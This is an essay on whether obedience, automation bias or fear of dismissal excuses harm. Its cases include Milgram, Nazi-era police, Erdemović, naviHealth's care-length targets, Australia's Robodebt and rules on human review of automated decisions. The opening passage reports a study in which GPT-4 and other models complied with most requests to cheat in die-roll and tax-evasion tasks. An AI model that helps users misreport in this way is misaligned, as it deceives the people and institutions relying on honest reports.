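A second experiment, with 801 people, gave very similar results. People seem to find it easier to cheat when they can tell a machine to aim for profit without saying how. But this may be more because the request is vague than because it goes to a machine. When people wrote instructions for the die-roll task in their own words, the researchers found no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

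The Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that human agents complied with 42% of requests to cheat fully on the die rolls, while GPT-4 complied with 93%. On a tax-evasion task, the figures were 26% and 61%. An explicit ban on misreporting, added to the end of the user's instructions, reduced the cheating most. GPT-4 and the three other models tested are now several generations old, so the rates may not hold for current systems. The human figures still show that subordinates often refuse, even when refusing costs them money.

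Delegating to a machine does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) describes a game in which players had to contribute enough between them to avoid a shared loss. Players who delegated their choices became more cooperative. The cheating experiments provide their strongest evidence about agency laundering. Like the participants in those experiments, a manager who sets a savings target and lets a program find the payments to stop is choosing the machine's goal, so a defence of obedience does not apply.

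### Why an explanation is not yet an excuse

The usual test for an excuse asks whether a normally law-abiding person would also have given in. Milgram's results seem to support the defence on this test, since 26 of 40 ordinary people went to 450 volts in the standard version of his experiment. If most people would do the same, a court might wonder how it could blame any one defendant.

But the test depends on what can fairly be expected of people as well as what they usually do. Most drivers may exceed the limit on an empty road, but each of them could still have slowed down. Milgram's volunteers could also have stopped, and 14 of the 40 did. Unlike many employees, they had nothing to lose by walking out. Small changes, such as two other people refusing, made nearly everyone stop. It is hard to call pressure irresistible when people can be led to resist it so easily, though it may be a reason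 for a lighter punishment.

A weak sense of agency doesn't excuse anyone by itself, either. If it did, people who had trained themselves to feel nothing would be the least guilty. The drone supervisors with only one available action had a better claim to be excused, because they felt less in control and really were. The people who gave shocks on Caspar's orders could have pressed a second button marked "no shock". Patrick Haggard, one of her co-authors, told Discover that "society as a whole must choose, through its law, the rules", though he added that laws need to fit what human minds can do.

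Automation bias may be a better excuse than obedience because it can affect people who are trying to do the right thing. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies. After hundreds of correct flags, an officer may not notice the wrong name on the next one. An officer who misses the mistake has not decided to go along with it, unlike Milgram's volunteers, who heard the learner protest and pressed the next switch.

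This excuse covers only the failure to notice. It does not excuse a manager who knows that attention fades and still gives each officer 400 files a day. According to Costandi in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest*, Caspar and her colleagues argued in 2016 that the law should focus less on those who obey orders and more on those who give them. Their experiments cannot establish that, because measuring how people feel when they press a button does not settle whom to punish. But the manager can plan for predictable lapses of attention, while the officer usually cannot.

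## Whether the person was free to refuse

Milgram's volunteers could walk out of the laboratory without losing anything. A soldier who refuses an order may go to prison, and a benefits officer who keeps overriding the program may lose their job. Either might say they knew the act was wrong but had no real choice. Soldiers have made this argument in court many times, and historians have checked how often it was true.

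### What happened to Germans who refused

In the 1950s and 1960s, West German courts tried men who had shot civilians during the war. Many pleaded *Befehlsnotstand*, or necessity under orders, claiming that refusing would have endangered their own lives or health. The risk of demotion, prison or transfer to a punishment unit was not enough for the plea. It often succeeded, probably because it seemed obvious that the SS killed people who disobeyed.

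In 1958 West Germany set up a central office to investigate Nazi crimes. Its researchers looked for cases in which a man had been severely punished for refusing to take part in a massacre, and could not find one. Commanders usually moved men who refused to other duties or another unit. Otto Freyer, an army captain posted to the Neuengamme concentration camp, had to supervise executions. His superiors thought he was too soft for the work, and he eventually got a transfer at his own request.

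Klaus Hornig, a police lieutenant, fared much worse. In 1941 he refused to have Soviet prisoners of war shot, citing section 47 of the military code, the old rule on criminal orders. He ended the war in Buchenwald, apparently for telling his men that they could refuse too, rather than for refusing himself.

Wartime records are too incomplete to prove that no commander ever shot a man for refusing, but defence lawyers had good reason to look for such a case and never found one. A defendant might still have believed that he was in danger. German military courts sentenced about 30,000 soldiers to death during the war, many of them for desertion, and a private who knew this might honestly have expected the same for refusing to shoot civilians. German law recognises that kind of mistake, but a man who never tried to get out of the shooting can hardly show that he stayed out of fear. The historian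 Sven Felix Kellerhoff thinks the killers feared exclusion from their group more than punishment.

### Reserve Police Battalion 101

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), the American historian Christopher Browning studied a group of killers, Reserve Police Battalion 101. Its roughly 500 men were mostly middle-aged reservists from Hamburg. On 13 July 1942 their commander, Major Wilhelm Trapp, assembled them outside the Polish village of Józefów. In tears, he told them to round up the village's 1,800 Jews, pick out the men who were fit to work, and shoot the women, the children and the old. Then he said any of the older policemen who did not feel up to it could step forward.

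One man did, and his captain berated him until Trapp intervened. Ten or twelve others followed, handed in their rifles and waited for other work. During the day, more men asked a sergeant to release them or slipped away. Browning estimates that 10% to 20% of those assigned to the firing squads avoided shooting or stopped; the others killed about 1,500 people.

Browning relied mainly on statements that the policemen gave to prosecutors in the 1960s. The men had strong reasons to lie, but they would probably have lied by saying that Trapp gave them no choice. Those who described his offer weakened their own defence, so they are easier to believe.

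Browning thinks pressure to conform explains much of the killing, because a man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades and looked weak. Daniel Goldhagen, who used the same records, argued in 1996 that the policemen were antisemites who thought the killing was right. Neither account supports a plea of duress. Browning also noticed that the men who dropped out usually said they were too weak for the job instead of saying the killing was wrong. This made it easier for Trapp to excuse them but did not help the victims. A benefits officer who quietly asks for a transfer doesn't help the claimants either, because a colleague will approve the same flags.

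### Erdemović and the threat of death

Dražen Erdemović seems to have faced a real threat. In July 1995 he was a 23-year-old soldier in the Bosnian Serb army, which had just captured Srebrenica. His unit went to a farm at Branjevo, where buses brought Muslim men for execution. Erdemović said he objected and was told that if he felt sorry for the men he could line up with them. He thought he had killed about 70 people.

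In October 1997 the appeal judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal ruled by three to two in Erdemović's case that duress can never fully excuse a soldier who kills innocent people, although it can reduce his sentence. Two judges in the majority, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald and Lal Chand Vohrah, argued that soldiers accept danger as part of the job and that the law should not let anyone kill the innocent to save himself. Antonio Cassese, dissenting, replied that the men at the farm would have died whatever Erdemović did, and that the law should not punish someone for failing to make a sacrifice that would save nobody. The tribunal had originally sentenced Erdemović to ten years, and in 1998 it resentenced him to five.

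The Rome Statute, adopted four months later, is closer to Cassese's view. It allows duress as a defence even to killing, if the person faced death or serious injury and did not intend to cause more harm than they were trying to avoid.

Cassese has the better argument if Erdemović's account is true. But the majority had reason to worry, because almost any member of a firing squad can say that someone else would have fired. Erdemović refused a second order that day, to kill about 500 men held in a public building in the nearby town of Pilica. Several comrades backed him and he came to no harm, but other soldiers killed the men. Like Milgram's experiments, this second refusal suggests that refusing is much easier when others support you, though it doesn't show that the threat at the farm was empty.

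### The soldier's bind in American law

Most soldiers who doubt an order have to guess how a court would later judge it, in situations less extreme than a massacre or a death threat. Maurer (2026) explains in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law* that American military judges presume an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and that a soldier disobeys it "at the peril of the subordinate". The presumption does not cover a patently illegal order, such as one to commit a crime.

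American troops learn in training that they have a professional duty to disobey unlawful orders. Maurer points out that no provision of military criminal law punishes a soldier simply for failing to disobey. But a soldier who commits a crime by following an order can be tried for that crime, under the same test that was applied to Calley.

| The order turns out to be | If the soldier obeyed | If the soldier refused |
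|---|---|---|
| Lawful | No offence | Guilty of disobedience |
| Unlawful, but not obviously | Has a defence, unless he knew | Not guilty, if the military judge agrees that it was unlawful |
| Obviously criminal | Guilty of the crime | Not guilty |

A soldier who cannot tell whether an order is lawful therefore takes less legal risk by obeying it. Maurer's example is a drone operator ordered to fire on a boat that allegedly carries drug traffickers. American forces carried out at least 35 such strikes in 2025, and most expert commentators concluded that they were illegal. Yet the order comes through the chain of command and concerns a military mission, and the operator could not learn from the official guidance that it is unlawful.

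Maurer wants Congress to define an unlawful order, to punish soldiers who fail to disobey one, and to encourage anyone in doubt to ask a military lawyer. The definition and the advice would help. The new offence could make things worse for a soldier with no time to ask, because he would risk prosecution whether he obeyed or refused. Advice also depends on lawyers being free to give it, and Maurer notes that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismissed the senior lawyers of the army and air force in February 2025.

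### How an employer can recreate the bind

A benefits officer who overrides a program's flag commits no crime, but an employer can still make following the program the safer choice without threatening anybody. Suppose the agency logs every override under the officer's name. The manager will then know whom to blame if the officer overrides a flag on a claimant who turns out to be a fraudster, but will blame the program if the officer follows a false flag. An officer who doesn't know whether a flag is right will therefore follow it, for much the same reason that the drone operator fires.

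An employer can also set targets. naviHealth, an American company that UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, manages the care of older people who have left hospital but are not ready to go home. Its program, nH Predict, estimates how many days each patient will need in a nursing home by comparing the patient with a database of six million others. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news outlet STAT obtained internal documents on how the company expected staff to use these estimates. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* reproduces their 2023 articles.

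In 2022 the company told case managers to keep their patients' stays within 3% of the days the program predicted. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so if the program predicted 100 days in total for ten people, their stays could add up to just under 101. A case manager could therefore get five extra days for a stroke patient only if others went home earlier than predicted.

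That target is hard to meet even with an accurate program. Suppose a case manager handles 300 patients a year, and the program predicts 17 days for each and is right on average, but individual stays have a standard deviation of eight days. The predicted total is 5,100 days, so the margin is 51 days, and the case manager would exceed it by chance in more than one year out of three. A spokesperson told STAT that the target was based on company-wide data, where such variation would mostly cancel out. But former case managers said that supervisors watched their individual figures closely.

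### Who could refuse at naviHealth

Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, was one of these case managers. When a 78-year-old man recovering from knee surgery could not climb the stairs in his home by his predicted discharge date, a manager told her to ask the nursing home whether it had taught him to go up and down on his bottom. She said it felt terrible to ask. The company put her on a performance plan and dismissed her in 2023 for missing her goals, including the length-of-stay target and paperwork deadlines.

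Lynch told angry families that she was just a messenger. Another employee, who had to phone rehabilitation facilities about refusals, told them, "It's what they're making us do." Both statements are close to the soldier's plea, though they point to the employer instead of the algorithm. They were also partly true. Case managers could recommend more days, but only a company physician could make the final decision. Lynch and the other case managers interviewed said most of their requests failed.

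The physicians had more freedom to refuse, so they had less of an excuse. In 2021, staff complained that one physician kept rejecting their recommendations, including for patients who still needed antibiotics through a drip. A supervisor replied that the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". If that is right, the physician had the power to refuse and did not use it. A target or a heavy caseload might reduce the physician's blame, but Ross and Herman report neither for physicians.

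UnitedHealth disputes this account. It says that physicians base refusals on Medicare's rules, that the program only helps families and carers to plan, and that the company judges staff on many factors. But managers clearly controlled how much discretion staff had. Separate rules had stopped front-line reviewers from approving rehabilitation for certain groups, such as most people who lived permanently in nursing homes, until managers suddenly dropped those rules in November 2023. "You tied our hands so tight," one employee said, "and then all of a sudden, you're just giving us freedom to approve stuff?"

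There is also evidence that patients found it harder to get care. According to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of requests for care after hospital in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Those figures concern permission to start care, not the length of a stay, and although the rise coincided with new software, it may have had other causes. The investigators said the figures were troubling whether software or people made the decisions, and warned that nurses and doctors may be pressured to "rubber-stamp" algorithms' recommendations.

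### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The first plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. Potter (2026) recounts in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* that the insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

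Potter also traces the widely repeated claim that the program is wrong 90% of the time to the complaint, which alleges that patients won about 90% of appeals but that only 0.2% of them appealed. At those rates, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals, and about 180 would succeed. Nobody would know how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong, and people with the strongest cases are probably more likely to appeal.

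Clough (2025) reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* that in February 2025 the judge allowed the breach of contract claims to continue. The judge held that federal law displaced several of the others. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about claims. The court may therefore have to decide whether a physician who signs what the program suggests has made a decision.

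Better evidence on pressure may soon be available. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, in its *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), required UnitedHealth to hand over documents going back to November 2017 about how its care coordinators and medical directors were paid, evaluated and disciplined. The company did not have to disclose the program's source code. In September UnitedHealth Group denied any liability in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

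No court has yet ruled on whether the program replaced the physicians' judgement. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of all affected patients, with the case expected to be ready for trial in December 2027. The court's later *Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and asked both sides to propose new dates, so a trial may be delayed.

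### How Robodebt created debts

A full public inquiry has examined Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits, compared the earnings that people had declared each fortnight with the annual income recorded by the tax office. Before the scheme, staff investigated when the figures disagreed, for instance by asking an employer for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference, often for a job that had ended years earlier. If the recipient did not reply or no longer had the payslips, a computer program divided the annual income evenly between the fortnights.

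Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, or A$1,000 in each of 13 fortnights. She then lost her job and properly claimed benefits for the other 13. Spread over 26 fortnights, her income looks like A$500 in every one:

| | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| What she earned in each | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Whether she claimed benefits | No | Yes |
| What the program assumed she earned in each | A$500 | A$500 |

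The program therefore treats her as having hidden A$500 a fortnight while claiming. Under a simplified version of the real rules, her benefit should fall by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 a fortnight. The program then calculates that the department overpaid her by A$175 a fortnight, since (500 − 150) × 0.5 = 175. Over 13 fortnights this makes a debt of A$2,275, although she owes nothing.

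Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year, but many people on benefits move in and out of work. It also had no legal basis, because entitlement depended on what a person earned in each fortnight. Staff had used averaging before, when they looked into about 20,000 cases a year, but by late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 a week.

The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. Two mothers told the inquiry about sons who had taken their own lives after the department pursued them for debts.

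Robodebt worked like the version of the benefits program that acts unless somebody stops it. But the claimant had to stop it, often without understanding how the department had calculated the debt. For many debts, there was no approving officer who could have refused.

### Staff who objected

In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging did not fit the legislation. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention that the law would have to change.

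Colleen Taylor, an experienced compliance officer, could see from individual files that the system was creating false debts. In early 2017 she wrote to Kathryn Campbell, the head of the Department of Human Services, to explain what was going wrong. Senior staff spoke to Taylor about it, but the scheme continued.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that heard benefits appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, so the question did not reach a higher court, whose ruling would have bound the department in other cases. Later that year the government did not renew Carney's appointment, though nobody has shown that his rulings were the reason. In 2018 an outside law firm advised the Department of Social Services that the practice was unlawful, and officials left the advice in draft.

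The scheme ended only after recipients took the government to court. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, a local government employee, the government conceded that averaging had not established a valid debt.

These objectors do not seem to have faced anything like military discipline. Taylor apparently suffered little for writing her letter, but it did not change much either. Critics who say that staff should have spoken up need to take that into account. Taylor had explained the fault to the head of her department, which was most of what anyone could reasonably ask of a person in her job.

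### Who has answered for Robodebt

A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023 that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Holmes found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to the cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed the cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejected this finding. Holmes also found that Campbell knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent, and that Campbell later failed to act on information suggesting the scheme was illegal.

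In September 2024 the Public Service Commissioner announced that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times between them. Those who had left could no longer lose pay or rank. The National Anti-Corruption Commission initially declined to investigate six people whom Holmes had referred to it, but reversed that decision in February 2025 after its inspector found that the commission's head had mishandled a conflict of interest.

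The government repaid what it had wrongly collected and agreed to pay another A$112 million in a settlement that a court approved in 2021. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million. By then, no court had convicted anyone over the scheme.

Campbell and her senior colleagues may have felt pressure too. Ministers wanted the savings, and an official who told them the law did not allow them risked their displeasure. Such pressure is common in government, but it is a very weak excuse because giving unwelcome advice is part of a senior official's job. They also had far more time than a soldier, with more than four years between the first legal warning and the end of the scheme.

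### Job loss, quotas and missing buttons

A court that refuses to treat ordinary military punishment as duress is unlikely to accept fear of dismissal as duress. Employees can also resign, whereas a soldier who leaves without permission commits a crime. For serious crimes, operators therefore have a weaker duress plea than soldiers, whose own pleas rarely succeed.

However, most harm done in offices is not a serious crime, and blame should depend on how the harm compares with what the person would have lost by refusing. Suppose an officer whose family relies on her wages is told she will lose her job unless she holds back A$50 for a week while someone checks a flag she thinks is wrong. It seems reasonable for her to comply and report the problem. The same threat would not excuse her if she helped to end nursing care for a patient who could not yet walk, though it would make her less blameworthy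 than the manager who threatened her.

She also has options between obeying and resigning. She can recommend a different decision, record that she disagrees, or tell the claimant how to appeal. These steps usually carry little risk, so fear of losing her job is a poor excuse for taking none of them. But an employer can make even these steps risky. Lynch said her supervisor told her that her patients were appealing too often and asked whether she was finding out why.

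A quota mainly takes away time. One naviHealth case manager, who had 27 patients and in one recent week had 40, said it was impossible to handle every case properly. That workload excuses missing a detail in a file, but not recommending an end to payment for a patient who was plainly too ill to leave. The 1% target also limited how much case managers could depart from the program's recommendations. A case manager who used the few spare days on the sickest patients, and let others go a little early, was making the best of a bad choice that somebody else had designed. Military discipline does not usually force this trade-off, because a soldier who refuses to shoot one prisoner does not use up his chance to spare the next.

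An operator who has no override button and no other way to stop a decision has a better defence than any soldier at My Lai. Calley's men could refuse to fire, and some did. An operator who can't stop the system from suspending a payment hasn't given in to pressure, because there was nothing to refuse, and could fairly be blamed only for failing to warn someone.

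## What responsible reliance on a tool requires

Before an operator can warn anyone about a mistake, they have to notice it, and that takes some preparation. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, set out four conditions that a person must meet to oversee a system effectively. For the benefits officer, they come to this:

- causal power: she can change what happens to the claimant;
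- epistemic access: she knows enough to see that something is wrong and what would help;
- self-control: she can decide what to do and then do it, which is hard if the work is so dull that anyone's mind would wander;
- fitting intentions: she wants to prevent the harm.

Sterz and colleagues hold that power, knowledge and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility. An agency that gives its officers an override button and then ignores every override has no working safeguard and no good reason to blame the officers when a mistake gets through.

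### Before, during and after use

Before she opens a file, the officer should know what the software is for and how it tends to fail, though she doesn't need to read its code. Perhaps it compares claimants' declared earnings with employers' payroll records, and most of its false flags involve people with similar names. An officer who knows this will check the date of birth first. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) holds the designer responsible for how well an AI performs, the doctor and the hospital jointly responsible for using it, and the doctor responsible for acting on its output. The same division of responsibility is a sensible starting point for a benefits program.

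While using the program, the officer has to notice when a case falls outside what it handles well, such as when a claimant has just changed their name. The officer also needs her own reason for the decision. "The payroll record shows wages in March and she declared none" is one, because the officer can look at both documents. "The score was 87" is a reason only if the officer knows how often scores like that have been right.

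The program's own explanation may not help the officer judge whether a flag is right. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), a paper from the EU's data protection supervisor, describes a study in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients from written case descriptions. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. In a test with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms, even experienced readers became less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The officer should therefore check a doubtful flag against something that did not come from the program.

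Afterwards she should report what she has seen. One false flag may be chance, but five in a week involving the same employer probably mean that the employer's records are wrong, and she may be the only person who has seen all five. She should also try to find out how her overrides turned out, because otherwise she cannot tell whether her decisions are better than the program's.

Someone relying on a tool should refuse to act, or stop the process if she can, when a mistake would do serious, irreversible harm and she has no time to check the facts. But "stop if in doubt" is not a safe rule everywhere, because waiting usually does little harm in a benefits office but can kill people in a cockpit or an emergency ward.

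### Blame for not finding out

Goodrich (2023, *In Defense of Moderation*) imagines a lifeguard, Anne, who pulls a drowning baby from a pool and gives it standard resuscitation. The baby dies, but would have lived if she had used the method for infants. Anne had never heard of that method because she had left her training for ten minutes to smoke, knowing she might miss something important.

At the poolside, Anne does her best with what she knows. If she is to blame for the death, it must be because of the cigarette. Philosophers call explaining blame this way "tracing". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains that a person who does not meet the conditions for responsibility when she acts can still be responsible if she met them at a suitable earlier time. The usual example is a drunk driver who has lost control by the time the car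 hits a child, but who could have decided earlier not to drink or not to drive.

The philosopher Holly Smith (1983) called the earlier choice a "benighting act" and compared three positions on blame for the harm that follows. Conservatives hold that culpable ignorance is no excuse, and moderates hold that it is a partial one. Liberals hold that it is a full excuse, so the person is to blame only for the earlier choice.

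Suppose two benefits officers skip the same briefing on false flags. One then acts on a false flag and stops an innocent person's payment, while the other happens never to see one. A liberal would blame them equally, since they made the same careless choice. Most people would probably put more blame on the officer who did the harm, which fits the moderate position that Goodrich defends. But the liberal view may be the better guide to discipline within an agency, because punishing only the unlucky officer leaves the other free to skip the next briefing.

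Blame need not always depend on a culpable failure to know something. In *Culpable Ignorance and Causal Deviance*, Yates considers cases in which a later wrong was a foreseeable result of an earlier act. An officer who takes on twice as many files for a bonus may be an example. She could foresee that she would make mistakes, even if she could not have known the particular facts she missed.

Tracing blame to an earlier choice is difficult if the person made that choice in ignorance too. Perhaps the officer skipped the briefing because she thought it was about the new telephones. Blame would then depend on a still earlier choice, such as deleting the email that announced the briefing, and she may have had an innocent reason for that too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers such as Michael Zimmerman and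 Gideon Rosen trace blame back until they reach something the person did while believing it was wrong, all things considered. Such acts seem to be rare, so much of the blame people ordinarily assign for ignorance would be unjustified.

Others break the chain sooner. Rudy argues in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance* that the chain relies on too narrow an idea of control. William FitzPatrick thinks that laziness or arrogance can make ignorance blameworthy even in someone who never saw it as a fault, as long as others could reasonably expect her to do better. Neil Levy objects that a person who doesn't recognise her own vice has no reason, from her own point of view, to correct it. His objection has less force at work than in private life, because an employer can tell staff that they must learn how a program fails. An officer who reads that instruction and ignores it knows she is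 neglecting a duty.

The law on superior orders is more lenient on this point. Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, it does not matter why a soldier failed to realise that an order was unlawful. A soldier who deliberately skipped his lessons on the laws of war could apparently still use the defence, provided the order was not manifestly unlawful.

Managers who adopt a program also give up knowledge and control in advance, because they cannot foresee each of its decisions. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) traces responsibility for unexpected harms back to the people who decided to hand a task to the system. In Porter's view, even if they had tested it carefully, they would be to blame if its purpose did not justify exposing others to the risk. This standard is strict, but it seems fair for an agency whose claimants had no say in whether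 to use the program.

### Hugh Thompson and Stanislav Petrov

On the morning of the My Lai massacre, Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson was flying an observation helicopter over the village. He and his crew, Lawrence Colburn and Glenn Andreotta, marked wounded villagers with smoke so that soldiers on the ground would help them, and watched an officer shoot one of them. Thompson landed beside an irrigation ditch and confronted Lieutenant Calley, who, by Thompson's account, said he was just following orders.

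Thompson took off again and saw American soldiers advancing on villagers who were hiding in a bunker. He landed between them, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they shot at the villagers, and had about ten people flown to safety. His angry reports by radio and at his base helped to end the killing. He received death threats after he testified about it, and the army did not properly honour the crew until 1998.

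Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, had to decide whether to trust a warning system. He was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles, and he knew the system was new and imperfect. Ground radar, which could have confirmed an attack some minutes later, detected nothing. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as launches.

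Petrov's doubts made sense even if the system was very good. Suppose it gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000 and never missed an attack, and the chance of a real attack was one in 100,000 on any night. In 100,000 nights there would be about 100 false alarms and one true one, so about 99% of alarms would be false. Petrov did not have such figures, and he later said he had thought the odds were about even. But a false report of an attack could have started a nuclear war, whereas waiting a few minutes for the radar would have done much less harm.

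Thompson could see soldiers killing unarmed people, so he had no doubt about the facts, and a second source of information would have added little. He needed the courage to oppose armed men on his own side, including an officer who outranked him. Petrov did not know whether the missiles existed, and courage would not have helped him find out. A brave officer who believed the satellites might have reported an attack without hesitating. Petrov needed grounds independent of the satellites for judging their alarm.

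A benefits officer who doubts a flag is usually in Petrov's position, and needs evidence, such as a payslip or a phone call, more than courage. But if she calls the claimant, finds that the flag is wrong, and her manager tells her to stop the payment anyway, her position is closer to Thompson's, though far less is at stake.

### Overriding a machine at the last minute

Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, argues that armies should not rely on the person at the end of the chain, even though Petrov's story might encourage them to. He thinks last-minute human overrides are the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat. His article was written for the Modern War Institute at West Point but gives his own view, not the academy's.

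Santoro imagines soldiers who see a white van after intelligence has linked one to a threat. They judge it by its route, its timing and how close it is to known threats. If those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, he argues, engineers can build them into a model. If the soldier relies on intuition instead, stress and tiredness make it a poor basis for deciding whether someone dies. Critics reply that combat is too varied for any model. Santoro answers that a situation too unusual for a system trained on extensive data will probably also defeat one tired person with a few seconds to think.

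He therefore thinks commanders and lawyers should decide in advance how to balance the risk of missing real threats against the risk of hitting innocent people, since any method of choosing targets will do some of both. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as an unusual pattern of strikes, instead of second-guessing individual targets.

Santoro is right that a soldier should not have to invent a policy on civilian deaths in ten seconds. The European Union paper also describes an old paradox, taken from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, in which engineers automate a task because a machine does it better and then ask a person to check the machine's work. Overrides reduce errors only if more than half of them are right.

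But a cue can be systematic and still be missing from the system's data. A soldier who sees children climbing out of the van has information that a model of vehicle movements lacks. Santoro's argument is strong when the operator has no more information than the system, but it does not apply to Petrov, who could wait for radar, or to an analyst at Minab with a recent picture of the playground.

Watching for patterns would also have done little to protect the school at Minab, since one outdated record among more than 1,000 targets hardly changes a pattern. Even a large change can take time to show. Suppose a system's error rate doubles from 5% to 10%. In 20 strikes, the expected number of mistakes rises from one to two, which could easily be chance. After 200 strikes, the system would have hit about 20 wrong targets instead of ten. That difference is hard to miss, but only if somebody has investigated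 all 200 strikes. An army that adopts Santoro's proposal therefore still has a use for a person who can stop a single strike, if that person has separate information and time to look at it.

### Whether reliance wears judgement away

Knowing when to reject a program's output takes practice, and an operator who nearly always accepts it gets very little. Aristotle held that people acquire practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and act on it, by exercising it. "We become just by doing just acts," he wrote. Some philosophers infer that, because most adults exercise much of their judgement at work, software that decides for them there could leave them morally less capable, even if its decisions were fairer than theirs. The loss might then spread to their private lives.

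Ringquist and Thompson, who both teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply this argument to the military in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (2026). They argue that repeatedly deferring to a tool forms a habit. A commander who habitually defers under time pressure may become worse at judging, even if every recommendation was sound. They call this "moral deskilling". They support the use of AI, and accept that a commander who ignored a helpful tool could lack prudence.

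The argument is plausible, but it rests on Aristotle's account of character, not on measurements of commanders before and after they used such tools. It also takes the decision-maker's perspective, and a claimant who would get the right answer from a program should not have to accept a wrong one so that an officer can practise.

A common reply is that the skill moves elsewhere. Few accountants now add long columns of figures by hand, but a good one can often tell that a spreadsheet is wrong. Choosing a tool, setting its limits and spotting its failures all take judgement, arguably more than routine files do. That reply holds for the people who do this work, but an agency that automates its decisions may need only a few of them. They also have to know what a good decision looks like, and today's supervisors mostly learned that by making decisions themselves.

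Ringquist and Thompson recommend that officers train both with and without AI, partly because they may lose access to it in war. A benefits agency could do something similar at little cost. An officer who handles 40 files a day could decide five of them before seeing the program's output, then check the output before her decision takes effect. Over 200 working days, she would make 1,000 unaided decisions. The agency could investigate a sample to compare her accuracy with the program's and see whether hers was falling from year to year. That would test the claim about lost judgement without making any claimant depend on the officer alone.

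### European rules on human review

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as stopping a benefit. The right has exceptions, for example where a law authorises the decision and protects the person's rights. European data protection authorities have advised that an organisation cannot escape the rule by adding a token human reviewer, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

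In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered who makes the decision when one organisation acts on another's score. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it.

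On this reasoning, a fraud score that staff almost always follow could count as the decision even though an officer approves it. The case concerned two separate organisations, so it is less certain that the reasoning applies to an agency that runs its own program. The European Union paper, which does not offer legal interpretation, similarly advises organisations to treat a system as if it were deciding by itself when operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

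The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

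*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) contrasts Article 22 of the GDPR, which concerns whether a human took part in the decision, with Article 14 of the AI Act, which concerns whether the oversight was effective. A person who watches a system and can step in may therefore protect people better than one who approves every case without reading it. But effectiveness is harder to inspect. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) observes that outsiders can see that an organisation assigned and trained someone, but that this is a poor guide to whether the person can really override the system.

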